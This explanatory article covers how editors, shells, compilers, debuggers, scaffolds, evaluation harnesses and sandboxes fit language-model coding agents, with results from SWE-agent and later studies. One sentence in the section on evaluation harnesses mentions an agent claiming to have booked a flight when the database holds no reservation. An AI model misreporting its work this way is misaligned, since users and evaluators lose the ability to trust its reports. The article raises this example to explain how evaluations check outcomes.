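# Development Tools, Test Harnesses and Sandboxes for Language-Model Agents

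## What are development environments, test harnesses and sandboxes, and what do they assume about their users?

A development environment is the set of programs a programmer uses to write, run and correct other programs. It usually includes a code editor, a compiler or interpreter that turns code into something a computer can execute, a debugger for tracing faults, and a way to run tests. A test harness, in the ordinary sense, is the code that runs those tests and collects the results. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach, so that a faulty or malicious program does little harm outside it.

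Engineers built these tools mostly for other engineers, long before language models could write working code. Language-model agents now use them too. A language-model agent (from here on, an agent) is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, contrasts them with earlier code generators, which answered one prompt with one piece of code. A small repair job shows how differently engineers and agents work.

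### One bug, fixed by a programmer

Suppose a program reads a web server's log file and lists the ten addresses visitors request most often. (This is also the example task in the survey.) The program crashes if a line in the log is missing a field.

The programmer opens the project in an integrated development environment (IDE), such as Visual Studio Code or PyCharm, which puts the editor, search, debugger and test runner in one window. She searches for the function that splits up the log lines. The editor colours the code according to its grammar and underlines a misspelt name as she types. She runs the program on the bad log and gets an error message with a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the crash. She glances at the last two or three lines. They don't explain the crash, so she sets a breakpoint in the debugger, which halts the program at a chosen line, and finds that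 one of the variables there is empty.

She adds a check that skips malformed lines. In a language such as C or Rust, she would then have to compile the new code. The compiler translates it into machine instructions and rejects anything that breaks the language's rules. Next she runs the test suite, a set of automated checks that each give part of the program a known input and compare the output with the correct one. She adds a test with a malformed log line so that the bug can't return unnoticed. Finally, she saves the change as a "commit" in version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main copy.

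She did this quickly largely because she remembered roughly where the function was from working on that file the week before, and because she ignored most of the text on her screen.

### The same bug, fixed by an agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent, in enough detail for a reader to follow the same repair through it.

The user types a request to fix the crash. Before sending it to the model, Codex adds general instructions, a list of the available tools with the format each one requires, a description of the sandbox and of which actions need the user's permission, and the name of the current folder. The model receives all this as tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, each often a short word or part of a word. It then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding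 program to run a command or function. The basic tool in Codex is a shell, the text interface through which people type commands to an operating system. A call to it contains the command and, optionally, a folder to run it in and a time limit.

For the log program, the first tool call might be a search for the function's name. Codex runs the search, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the entire prompt back to the model. Later calls print the file, edit it, and run the test suite. If a test fails, Codex adds the failure output to the prompt and the cycle continues. It stops when the model produces a message to the user without another tool call.

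A model by itself has no loop and no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), so Codex has to resend the whole conversation with each request. At the tenth step, the agent's only information about this particular bug is what the prompt contains. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request carries about *nk* tokens, and *n* requests together carry about *n*(*n* + 1)*k*/2. A hundred steps of a thousand tokens each would therefore send about five million tokens for a conversation only a hundred thousand tokens long. Bolin confirms that the data sent by Codex grows quadratically. The amount of computation need not grow that fast, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier work as long as the old prompt is an exact beginning of the new one. Changing the list of tools halfway through a conversation is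 enough to prevent this reuse.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time, and it has to hold both the model's input and its output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter substitute. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's description of its hosted agent service, points out the weakness of such methods: it is hard to know in advance which tokens later steps will need.

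An agent does much the same job as the programmer did, though the mechanics differ. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI assistant that looks for bugs must locate the fault, try to reproduce it unless it is trivial, write a fix, then build and verify that fix. The assistant must also state what it could not build or test, because unverified reports already waste too much of the maintainers' time.

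### Scaffolds, evaluation harnesses and sandboxes

Many people use "harness" for the program that assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls and keeps the loop going, but many also use it for the program that tests agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines both. It defines an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, handling tool calls and returning results. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that gives agents their tasks, runs many of them at once, records the steps, grades the results and adds up the scores. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* uses the word in both senses. Its title refers to building agents, and the text also discusses when to set up "a complex evaluation harness".

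Some writers also distinguish between parts of the agent. Hugging Face's glossary uses "harness" for the part that calls the model and decides when to stop, and "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that the model works from. It also notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. One of the glossary's writers could not reconcile the explanations he heard at a large machine-learning conference in 2026. Below, "scaffold" means the whole program around the model, and "evaluation harness" means the program that tests the result.

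To measure how well an agent makes repairs like the one above, an evaluator turns the broken log program and a definition of success into a *task*. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the evaluation harness gives the agent several attempts, or *trials*. The complete record of a trial is its *transcript*, and the final state of the files is its *outcome*. A *grader*, here most likely the test suite, scores each trial. Anthropic separates transcript from outcome because an agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The evaluation harness always runs the model and the scaffold together, so the score measures their combined performance.

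The commands themselves run in a sandbox, a term used for both a place to work and a set of restrictions. Anthropic's engineers define the sandbox in their hosted service as a place where Claude can run code and edit files. In Codex, the sandbox mainly restricts which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network. Bolin notes that these restrictions apply only to the shell tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Sandboxes also differ in strength, from restrictions on a single process to a separate virtual machine.

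### What the tools take for granted about people

Designers of programming tools seldom write down what they assume about the user. *Command Line Interface Guidelines*, by Prasad, Firshman and colleagues, comes close. Its first principle is "human-first design", and it accordingly advises developers to suggest a correction when the user mistypes, avoid printing alarming stack traces, and print enough output to show that the program hasn't hung, but not so much that the user misses the important line.

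Early Unix programmers expected other programs to be the main users of their commands, and conventions from that time survive. A command still returns zero if it succeeded and some other number if it failed, so a script can check the result without parsing any text. Command-line tools have therefore had non-human users for half a century, but those users were scripts that did exactly what a programmer had written. An agent is more like a person at a keyboard, who tries a command, gets an error, changes the command and tries again.

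Six assumptions about that person matter for agents, and they do not all fail in the same way.

**The user sees a screen.** *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early study of interfaces for agents, stated that models lacked the visual ability to operate graphical applications. Agents now work from screenshots, using mouse clicks and keystrokes, but they still receive information differently from people. A programmer notices an underlined word without asking for it, whereas an agent gets a picture of the screen only when its scaffold supplies one. Anthropic found, for its browser agent, that reading a page's underlying structure is fast but uses many tokens, while screenshots are slower and use fewer. It therefore tests whether the agent picks the right method for the page.

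**The user can skim.** This assumption fails more clearly. People can easily ignore needless text, but a model has to process all of it, as Yang and colleagues observed, and distracting text can make its work worse. Anthropic's advice on managing context describes models as having a finite "attention budget". They remain highly capable with long inputs but may become less precise at finding and connecting information in them. Two thousand lines of build output might annoy a programmer for a few seconds, but they take up room in an agent's prompt at every later step until something removes them.

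**The user remembers yesterday.** By default, an agent does not remember earlier sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), which announced a developer workshop in May 2026, still said that agents lose everything they have learned when a session closes, and offered to teach developers how to fix this. Such remedies are improving. That same month, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and tidies the agent's stored notes. Engineers can therefore narrow this gap by adding tools, which is not true of every item here.

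**Development tools assume that their users work at human speed.** The problems this causes with agents are clearest in version control. Anthropic reports that the number of changes its staff and agents merge per day grew more than tenfold, that source control became its biggest development bottleneck, and that it moved to a system of its own within five months. GitHub, which hosts code for much of the industry, has the same trouble. The Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) reports in *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* that GitHub handled about 1 billion commits in all of 2025 and then 275 million in a single week of 2026. By August, the company said commits had doubled again in four months (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). The site went down for more than three hours that month, and *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding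 platform* (Bishop, 2026) attributed its repeated failures to AI coding tools, which had created more load than GitHub had planned for.

Agents only partly explain the outages. The immediate cause of one in February was a GitHub team's decision to refresh a cache every two hours instead of every twelve. GitHub's chief technology officer blamed fast-growing load, services so closely coupled that a local fault spreads, and weak protection against clients that behave abnormally. That weak protection reflects an assumption that few users will send requests as fast as a machine can.

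**Tools assume there is only one copy of the user.** A programmer usually has one working copy of the code. An operator can run as many copies of an agent as the budget allows, and if two of them edit the same folder, one may overwrite the other's work. In a research project at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, thousands of parallel agents built a web browser called FastRender (Willison 2026, an interview with the engineer behind it). Ordinary editors were not designed for that many users working at once.

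**The user is accountable.** Whoever submits a change to the Linux kernel adds a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies, among other things, the right to contribute the code. The kernel's maintainers forbid agents from adding this line, since only a human can legally make that certification, and they hold the human submitter responsible for reviewing everything the AI wrote. The rule shipped with version 7.0 of the kernel. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces it to a meeting in late 2025, where the maintainers would not negotiate on human accountability. Better tools cannot remove this difference between human and agent users, and if a person must answer for every line, the work is again limited by how fast people can read.

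### The claim of a gap

Wang and colleagues state the problem most directly, in section 5.5 of their survey. They argue that most languages, compilers, debuggers and development environments are designed for human developers and put ease of use and readability ahead of "structured, machine-consumable feedback". Agents therefore have trouble working out why something failed, what a change to the code has caused, and what a build error means. In the survey's examples, a compiler may report in a short, coarse message that it could not apply an optimisation, with little detail about what blocked it, or reject a program over a type error (such as text where the code needs a number) without showing how the error arose. Short messages are helpful to people, but Wang and colleagues argue that an agent needs the intermediate steps.

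To remedy this, they propose that toolchains expose more of their inner workings: the intermediate forms of a program between source text and machine code, a record of each transformation, and feedback in a fixed structure that software can read field by field. They also propose that languages let programmers state their intentions explicitly, so that an agent doesn't have to guess them.

The survey bases this diagnosis on the design of the tools and on other people's studies. It has no experiment comparing an agent given readable messages with one given structured messages. But readable output may suit language models rather well, because they learned from enormous quantities of text that people wrote for each other. Some of the structure also already exists. The survey mentions the Language Server Protocol, a standard through which editors obtain information about code, and programming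 libraries that expose a compiler's analysis, and it counts their wider adoption as part of what is missing. The models it discusses date from 2025 or earlier, so a weakness in reading error messages could be a property of those models more than of the compilers.

The claim also covers only part of the mismatch. It applies directly to skimming and somewhat to memory, because a tool that tracked which edit caused which failure would spare the agent from keeping track. But even a perfectly structured error message would not relieve a version-control server under fourteen times its former load or make anyone answerable for the code. The following sections test the claim, starting with the tools named in it, and separately examine the problems that better feedback would not solve.

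## Why do editors, shells, compilers and debuggers made for people fit agents poorly?

Much of the measured evidence goes back to SWE-agent, the system with which Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a language model does better with commands written for it. They coined the term agent-computer interface for the commands an agent may use and the form in which the computer's responses reach it. They kept the model fixed, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and varied the interface. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real issues that users and developers had reported in twelve Python packages. The agent receives the text of an issue and has to change the package's code so that a set of tests passes. (How fairly such tests score a fix is a matter for a later section.)

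On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the tasks. The same model with an ordinary Linux shell solved 11.0% with a worked demonstration in its prompt and 7.3% without one. SWE-agent's prompt also included a demonstration, but removing it lowered the score by only 1.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the shell, perhaps because a good interface needs less explaining.

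SWE-agent ran on top of a Linux shell, and the model could still use ordinary commands at any time. The gain therefore came mostly from the form of the commands and much less from new abilities. This is unusual because, as *The Devil Is in the Interface (2026)* points out, studies of new agent tools often change both at once.

These scores are old, and the next section covers whether the advantage has lasted. The experiment is still useful because Yang and colleagues also changed SWE-agent's interface one part at a time.

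| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| All earlier outputs stay in the prompt | 15.0% |
| Edit command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

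One percentage point here is three tasks, so the agent solved seven fewer tasks without the search commands. Yang and colleagues found that the average score varied little between runs, though the set of solved tasks changed considerably. The larger drops are more reliable than the smaller ones.

### Screens, keypresses and silence

Much of an editor's help is visual, such as the line under a misspelt name. But syntax errors are easy to describe in text, and SWE-agent's edit command did this using a linter, a program that checks source code for mistakes without running it. If an edit introduced a serious error, the command discarded the edit, printed the error with the surrounding code, and prompted the model to try again.

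Without this check the score fell to 15.0%, probably because one bad edit tends to lead to another. Even with the check, 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark included at least one failed edit. Agents trying to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

Other help in an editor depends on a mouse. A developer hovers over a function's name to see its documentation and clicks to reach its definition. *SWE-Master (2026)* describes how this information comes from a language server, a background program that analyses code and answers an editor's requests through the Language Server Protocol. An agent can send the same requests without a mouse. *ReCodeAgent (2026)*, a system that translates whole projects from one programming language to another, returns the hover text, errors and warnings as the results of tool calls. With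 the tools in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal (2026)*, the agent supplies only a file path and the name of a function or variable, and the software finds the right server and translates the request.

Programs that wait for keyboard input can hang an agent. In the simplest scaffold, the agent issues a command, and the scaffold waits for it to finish before sending the output to the model. But a terminal text editor doesn't finish until somebody types the command to quit, and an installer may pause for confirmation. The model could supply the input, but the scaffold doesn't call the model again until the program ends, so the agent stays stuck unless there is a time limit.

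The remedy is a session that stays open between tool calls. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a test environment whose terminal can either run a command to the end or keep a session open, so that the agent can read what the program has printed so far and send the next line of input. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, also built a non-blocking session before giving an agent a debugger. Neither group measured how many tasks an agent fails because a program hangs, so the size of this problem is unknown.

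Too little output is also a problem for agents. By Unix convention, a command that moves or edits a file prints nothing if it succeeds. A person sees the prompt return and carries on, but an agent receives an empty result. SWE-agent replaced the empty result with the message "Your command ran successfully and did not produce any output."

Silent commands are a bigger problem when the agent changes code. With only a shell, it can rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, which substitutes text by pattern. Rewriting the file is wasteful and invites copying errors, `sed` is awkward for changes that span several lines, and neither shows the result. The agent has to spend another turn printing the file or risk building on a mistake. SWE-agent's edit command replaced a range of lines in one step and then showed the new version. Removing it caused the largest drop in the table, to 10.3%, slightly below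 the plain shell. Missing output can't explain the whole drop, because the agent also lost the multi-line edit and the syntax check.

### How much text to show

An agent needs to find the relevant code before it can change anything. In a shell it usually does this with `grep`, which prints every line that contains a given string, and on a large project, many of those lines can be irrelevant. Yang and colleagues therefore tried the kind of search found in editors such as Vim and Visual Studio Code, which shows one match at a time, with some surrounding lines, and moves to the next when the user asks. The agent did worse with this tool (12.0%) than with no special search tool (15.7%).

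When a search shows one match at a time, a person stops when a result looks right, or gives up after a few and types a more specific query. The agent tended to call `next` until it had seen every match, which used up its budget or its context window. SWE-agent's own search command listed all the matches in brief if there were 50 or fewer. If there were more, it listed none and suggested a narrower query, so the agent didn't have to judge for itself when to stop and refine the search.

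File viewing involves the same trade-off, and the cost is easy to estimate. One file in the SWE-agent study, part of an equation solver, has 3,093 lines. Assume that each line takes 10 tokens. The whole file is then 30,930 tokens, about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's context window of 128,000, while a window of 100 lines is 1,000 tokens. Suppose the agent looks at the file once and then takes 20 further turns, and that nothing removes the text from the prompt. The model receives it again at each turn:

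- whole file: 20 × 30,930 = 618,600 tokens
- 100-line window: 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 tokens

Viewing the whole file once thus adds almost 600,000 tokens to the run. The comparison somewhat overstates the window's advantage, since it assumes the agent already knows which hundred lines it needs. Paging through the entire file would take 31 windows, and each new window requires a turn in which the scaffold sends everything else again.

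SWE-agent reduced token use further by keeping only the last five outputs in full and collapsing each older one to a single line. Under that rule, the whole file would appear in five requests and use 154,650 tokens, while the window would use 5,000. Keeping every output in full lowered the score to 15.0%, so the old text apparently also distracted the model. The drawback today is that collapsing an old output changes the earlier part of the prompt, which limits how much earlier computation the provider can reuse.

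Showing the agent less of a file isn't always better, however. With a 30-line window, it solved 14.3% of the tasks, not much more than when it saw the whole file.

### Four principles for an agent's interface

Yang and colleagues drew four design principles from this work. Commands should be simple, with few options and short documentation, since many shell commands have dozens of options that the model would need to learn from examples. Commands should also be compact, so that a common operation such as changing ten lines takes only one call. Feedback should show the agent what its last action did to the files, without unnecessary detail. The interface should also have guardrails, such as the syntax check, that catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

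A human user might ask for much the same, but each step takes more work for an agent. A person can press a key to see the next search result in a fraction of a second, while an agent needs a complete request to the model. This makes interfaces with many small steps inefficient for agents, even when people find them pleasant. The principles can also conflict, since a command that does more in one step usually needs more arguments, and concise feedback can leave out too much, as the 30-line window shows.

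The researchers designed the interface by reading GPT-4 Turbo's transcripts and testing settings on a separate set of development tasks, so the design may partly reflect that model's habits. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the Lite tasks with the same interface, which shows that the interface works with a second model. But the researchers published no result for Claude with a plain shell, so we don't know how much the interface helps it.

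### What a compiler's errors are worth

Wang and colleagues consider compiler errors too terse for agents. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested how much unmodified compiler errors help agents. They gave 699 small C programming tasks to 16 models, ranging from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model first made a single attempt on its own. In the agent version, the compiler gcc checked the program. If it failed to compile, the model got the code back with the error message and tried again, up to five attempts in all.

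Every model produced more programs that compiled, with gains of 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3, the largest model, went from 92.0% to 99.9%. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters gained the most, going from 18.0% to 97.4%, but its gain may have little to do with debugging. Its second attempts shared almost no text with its first attempts, which suggests that the compiler's error message mostly prompted it to write a proper program in place of something else.

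Kjellberg and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many more models succeeded as agents with a compiler than when working alone. In the group with the most improvement, the number of failed programs fell from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by 75%, and undefined references (calls to functions that don't exist, or a missing main function) by 87%. Errors were bound to fall steeply in this group because it was selected for improvement. The percentages show which kinds of error the compiler's feedback helped with most, but they don't predict how many errors a compiler would remove on a new task.

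The researchers acknowledge two further weaknesses in the design. The agents had five attempts and the models alone had one, so some of the gain may come from trying again. Also, a program that compiles can still do the wrong thing. The researchers checked three tasks by hand for all 16 models. Of the 48 programs in each group, the agents got 16 correct and 14 incorrect, while the models alone got 12 correct and 26 incorrect. Most of the improvement came from programs going from incorrect to partly correct.

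The pattern of errors partly supports Wang and colleagues. The feedback helped most when the message identified the faulty line or missing function, and less when the cause wasn't clear from the message. For instance, some models wrote Python when the task called for C. A C compiler reports this as syntax errors, and these failures fell by only 43.6%. The smallest fall, 35.7%, was for answers that mixed code with explanation that the scaffold couldn't separate from it.

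On the other hand, an ordinary message with a line number was enough even for models far weaker than today's best. But the experiment compared giving models a message with giving them none, so it did not test the structured messages that Wang and colleagues propose.

### Debuggers and the cost of stepping

In pdb, Python's standard debugger, `b 42` sets a breakpoint at line 42, `n` runs the next line, and `p total` prints the variable `total`. Programmers type these commands in quick succession, often with only a vague idea of what they are looking for.

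Xiang and colleagues argue that stepping through code in a debugger such as pdb suits agents badly because each command needs a full call to the model and returns little information. In one of their examples, a function in the astronomy library Astropy gives a wrong answer without crashing. An agent went through 29 pdb interactions without clear progress, then gave up and wrote a test script. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the agent tried pdb on 191 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. On those 191 tasks, it ran `n`, the command that executes the next line, an average of ten times per task, and it abandoned the debugger in 53% of them.

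An alternative debugging tool works with whole functions. The agent names a function, and the tool returns a record of one call to it, with the arguments, the return value, every line that ran, and every variable each line changed. For a long loop, it shows only the first and last iterations. The agent can also ask for a tree of which functions called which, or stop only at calls that meet a condition. In the Astropy case, the tree shows a function receiving correct data and returning a corrupted table. The record of that call shows the line that fills part of the table with ones instead of the proper values.

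With this interface the agent solved 63.8% of the tasks, compared with 55.0% without a debugger and 55.8% with pdb. The interface cost $1.28 a task, compared with $1.62 for pdb. Weaker models gained less. GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 36.2% with the interface, and did slightly worse with pdb than without a debugger.

Yuan and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because plain pdb helped some of their agents a lot. It had no clear effect on short programming exercises, but on SWE-bench Lite it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 37.2% to 48.4%, and to 52.1% when the agent got the debugger only after five attempts at a fix. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 10.7% to 30.2%. GPT-4o lost about two points when it had pdb from the start.

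The explanation is probably that the agents started with different tools. Yuan and colleagues' basic agent could view files, rewrite them and run the tests, but it had no shell, so pdb gave it its only convenient way to run a line of code and see the result. The agents in the other studies could already do this with a short script.

| Experiment | Had a shell already? | Without pdb | With pdb added |
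|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Lite | No | 37.2% | 48.4% |
| Xiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7, SWE-bench Lite | Yes | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Magnuson and colleagues, Nemotron-3-Ultra, SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Magnuson and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B, SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 56.7% | 57.9% |

The experiments also differ in other ways (Yuan and colleagues let their agents read the tests, and Xiang and colleagues didn't), so the comparison is only suggestive. The last two rows come from *Pdb or Not to Be*, in which Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) tried to separate the value of the debugger from that of the tools around it. They ran two openly available models three times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they replaced the shell with pdb and changed almost nothing else, Nemotron-3-Ultra's score fell from 56.7% to 49.6%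 and GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 40.3%. The agents with pdb still had tools for searching, editing and running tests, but they had to use the debugger successfully before they could edit, because in early trials they had changed files without looking at the program's state.

A debugger could still be worth having if it solved different bugs from the shell. In any single pair of runs it appears to, since each agent solves some tasks that the other misses. But two runs of the *same* agent also differ. Magnuson and colleagues therefore asked whether a shell run paired with a debugger run solves more than two shell runs. Suppose the shell agent solves a task in *c* of its three runs and the debugger agent in *d* of its three. If one run of each is picked at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is

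1 − (3 − *c*)(3 − *d*)/9.

Across all tasks, the mixed pair solved 60.3% with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two shell runs solved more, 62.7% and 64.7%, so most of the debugger's apparent speciality was due to chance.

In an earlier trial by the same researchers, with one run per agent, Nemotron's debugger agent even scored higher than its shell agent, 57.0% to 55.6%. Small differences in this literature are therefore weak evidence. The shell agent's scores varied by about a point between runs, so Xiang and colleagues' 0.8-point gain from pdb could easily be noise. Their 8.8-point gain from the function-level interface is much less likely to be noise, although they report only one figure for each agent.

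The null result is limited because SWE-bench Verified contains only Python and has few of the large, complex failures for which programmers most value a debugger. Only 22 of its 500 reference fixes touch three or more files.

Current models rarely need to run a short program to find a fault in it. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles and asked agents to point to the faulty line. Agents based on three recent models found 98.2 to 99.9% of the faults by reading only the source code. When the researchers disguised the programs, for instance by rewriting loops and adding useless code, the agents still found at least 96.7%.

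When the instructions encouraged the agents to use a debugger and run test scripts, two of the three models eliminated more than 60% of their remaining errors on the disguised programs, while the third was already at 99.9% accuracy. The two models' accuracy rose by 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, but the agents used 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on these programs. They usually just ran the code or answered without running it, and still kept most of the benefit.

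These were puzzle solutions, typically 8 to 19 lines long before they were disguised, and the agents only had to find the fault. The result is therefore weak evidence about bugs spread across a large codebase. The debugger's poor results are less surprising in programs this short, because an agent that can work out a variable's value by reading has less reason to stop the program and print it. Daxerer and colleagues note that earlier models correctly predicted the output of 46 to 81% of very short Python functions, and that recent ones manage 93 to 98%.

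### Language servers against plain text search

A language server should suit an agent better than a debugger does. It gives exact answers in a fixed format, much as Wang and colleagues recommend. When an agent asks where a program uses a function, the server returns the actual uses, whereas `grep` also returns comments that mention it and unrelated functions with the same name.

Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, found that toolmakers often claim a language server saves tokens but seldom measure it. Xu compared a language server with `grep`, a text search tool, on three Claude models. In the first test, an agent read a bug report and named the files that needed changing. With the language server, Opus 4.8 used 6% more tokens than with `grep`, and Sonnet 4.6 used 118% more. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, used 26% fewer. The bug reports usually named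 the relevant function, so a text search could find it directly.

The language server did better than `grep` when the agent had to list every place that calls a given function. With Opus 4.8, all the calls the agent reported using the language server were real, compared with 76% using `grep`. With either tool, the agent missed about a third of the calls, seemingly because it stopped looking too early. The language server's advantage disappeared for functions with distinctive names and was largest for names like `stream` or `html`, which also appear in comments and ordinary text.

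Opus still used 19% more tokens on this task because the server returns only a file name and a line number for each use. The server was designed for editors, where the user clicks on a result to see the code, but an agent has to take another turn to open the file. `grep`, by contrast, prints the matching line.

Xu then had the agents rename functions across several files. They completed every rename with `grep`, but 67% with the language server, or 83% when each result included the surrounding lines of code. The remaining failures included a missed comment that mentioned the old name. A language server leaves out comments by design, but a rename has to change them. The server also had to load the project first. When queried before loading finished, it returned only one of a function's fourteen uses, with no warning that the list was incomplete. A programmer who keeps an editor open all day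 would seldom notice this, but an agent starting in a fresh sandbox can easily run into it.

All of this evidence comes from five or six tasks of each kind, with two or three runs per task, on small libraries that the models had probably seen in training, so the explanations are more convincing than the exact percentages.

Training may also account for some of the poor fit. When free to choose their tools, Xu's agents used the language server in at most 6% of searches for the file to change, but in about half when the task was to list a function's uses. He suspects that models prefer `grep` partly because their training data contains a great many examples of people typing it and hardly any direct requests to language servers. Magnuson and colleagues raise the same possibility for debuggers. They also noticed that models kept using the name `search_replace` for an editing tool named `replace_text`,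 and accepting both names stopped the failures. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, practice should help, and they cite a 2026 study, SWE-PDB, in which training made models better at using pdb and at fixing bugs.

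## Do stronger models still need interfaces of their own?

SWE-agent's purpose-built commands clearly helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but the team behind them later built mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only one tool, the Linux shell bash. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. If current models do just as well with it, much of the misfit described so far came from weaknesses in early models rather than in the tools.

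### Three views of the gap

mini-swe-agent's developers lean towards the view that newer models no longer need elaborate scaffolds. In the project description, they ask, "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?" They reason that scaffolds had to be elaborate when companies trained language models mainly to chat, but that companies now train them to work as coding agents. With Claude Sonnet 4, an early version of mini-swe-agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 70% that Anthropic had reported for its own scaffold. A later project description gives a score above 74%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 82.0% with the same agent, at $2.42 a task.

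The shell-only agent has also become a standard way to compare models. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model with it for one of their rankings, so that custom scaffolds don't affect the results. According to the research group Epoch AI, a newer coding benchmark, DeepSWE, uses it for all current entries.

Other researchers hold that the scaffold still matters a great deal. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed what one model could accomplish by changing only the scaffold, and concluded that evaluators should test the model and scaffold together. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, put more weight on the price of each solved task, the wait, and the supervision the agent needs. These matter to developers who use an agent every day, and a pass rate doesn't measure them.

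A third group would change the software instead. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, regard agent-computer interfaces such as SWE-agent's as transitional, because these interfaces adapt agents to programs designed for people. They would build programs from "invocable capabilities", small self-contained functions that an agent can call reliably without a person's help. For example, a person using a server-management website might restore an earlier version of a program by opening a page, picking the version and clicking a button. An agent would instead make a single call containing the program's name and a version number. The capability's published contract would list the permitted values, what the call changes, how it can fail, and whether the agent can safely repeat it.

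*Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two separate workbenches. People would set goals and review results in an "Agent Command Environment", and agents would work in an "Agent Execution Environment" built for speed and parallel work. The two sides would exchange documents under version control. For example, an agent would file a consultation request when it faced a difficult trade-off, and would submit finished work with evidence that it is ready to merge. Hassan and colleagues insist that this is "not a temporary scaffold for current AI limitations". They argue that as agents improve, the main question becomes what an organisation can responsibly delegate.

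### One model under several scaffolds

A model that scores high with a plain shell might score even higher with a better interface. To find out, researchers have to test the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolds, and several did so in 2026.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source product OpenCode. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three openly available models on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a third scaffold, Pi. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds with deepagents, a scaffold that works with any company's models, on 80 tasks from a private collection.

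| Study and model | Tasks | Score by scaffold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code 81%, shell only 82%, OpenCode 84% | 1.08 |
| Liu and Han, GLM-5.3-Flash | The same 45 | Claude Code 46%, shell only 42%, OpenCode 40% | 3.2–4.0 |
| Liu and Han, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 445 others in SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code 83%, shell only 82%, OpenCode 84% | 1.03 |
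| Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 642 in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Shell only 97.5%, Pi 96.0%, OpenCode 97.7% | 2.0 (shell only to Pi) |
| Arjmandi, Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 private tasks | Anthropic's 48.8%, neutral 50.0% | 1.3–1.6 |
| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | 80 private tasks | OpenAI's 55.6%, neutral 54.4% | 1.2 |

The cost ratio is the more expensive scaffold's figure divided by the cheaper one's. That figure is the price per attempted task in Liu and Han's rows, tokens per solved task in Dan and colleagues' row, and the price per solved task in Arjmandi's.

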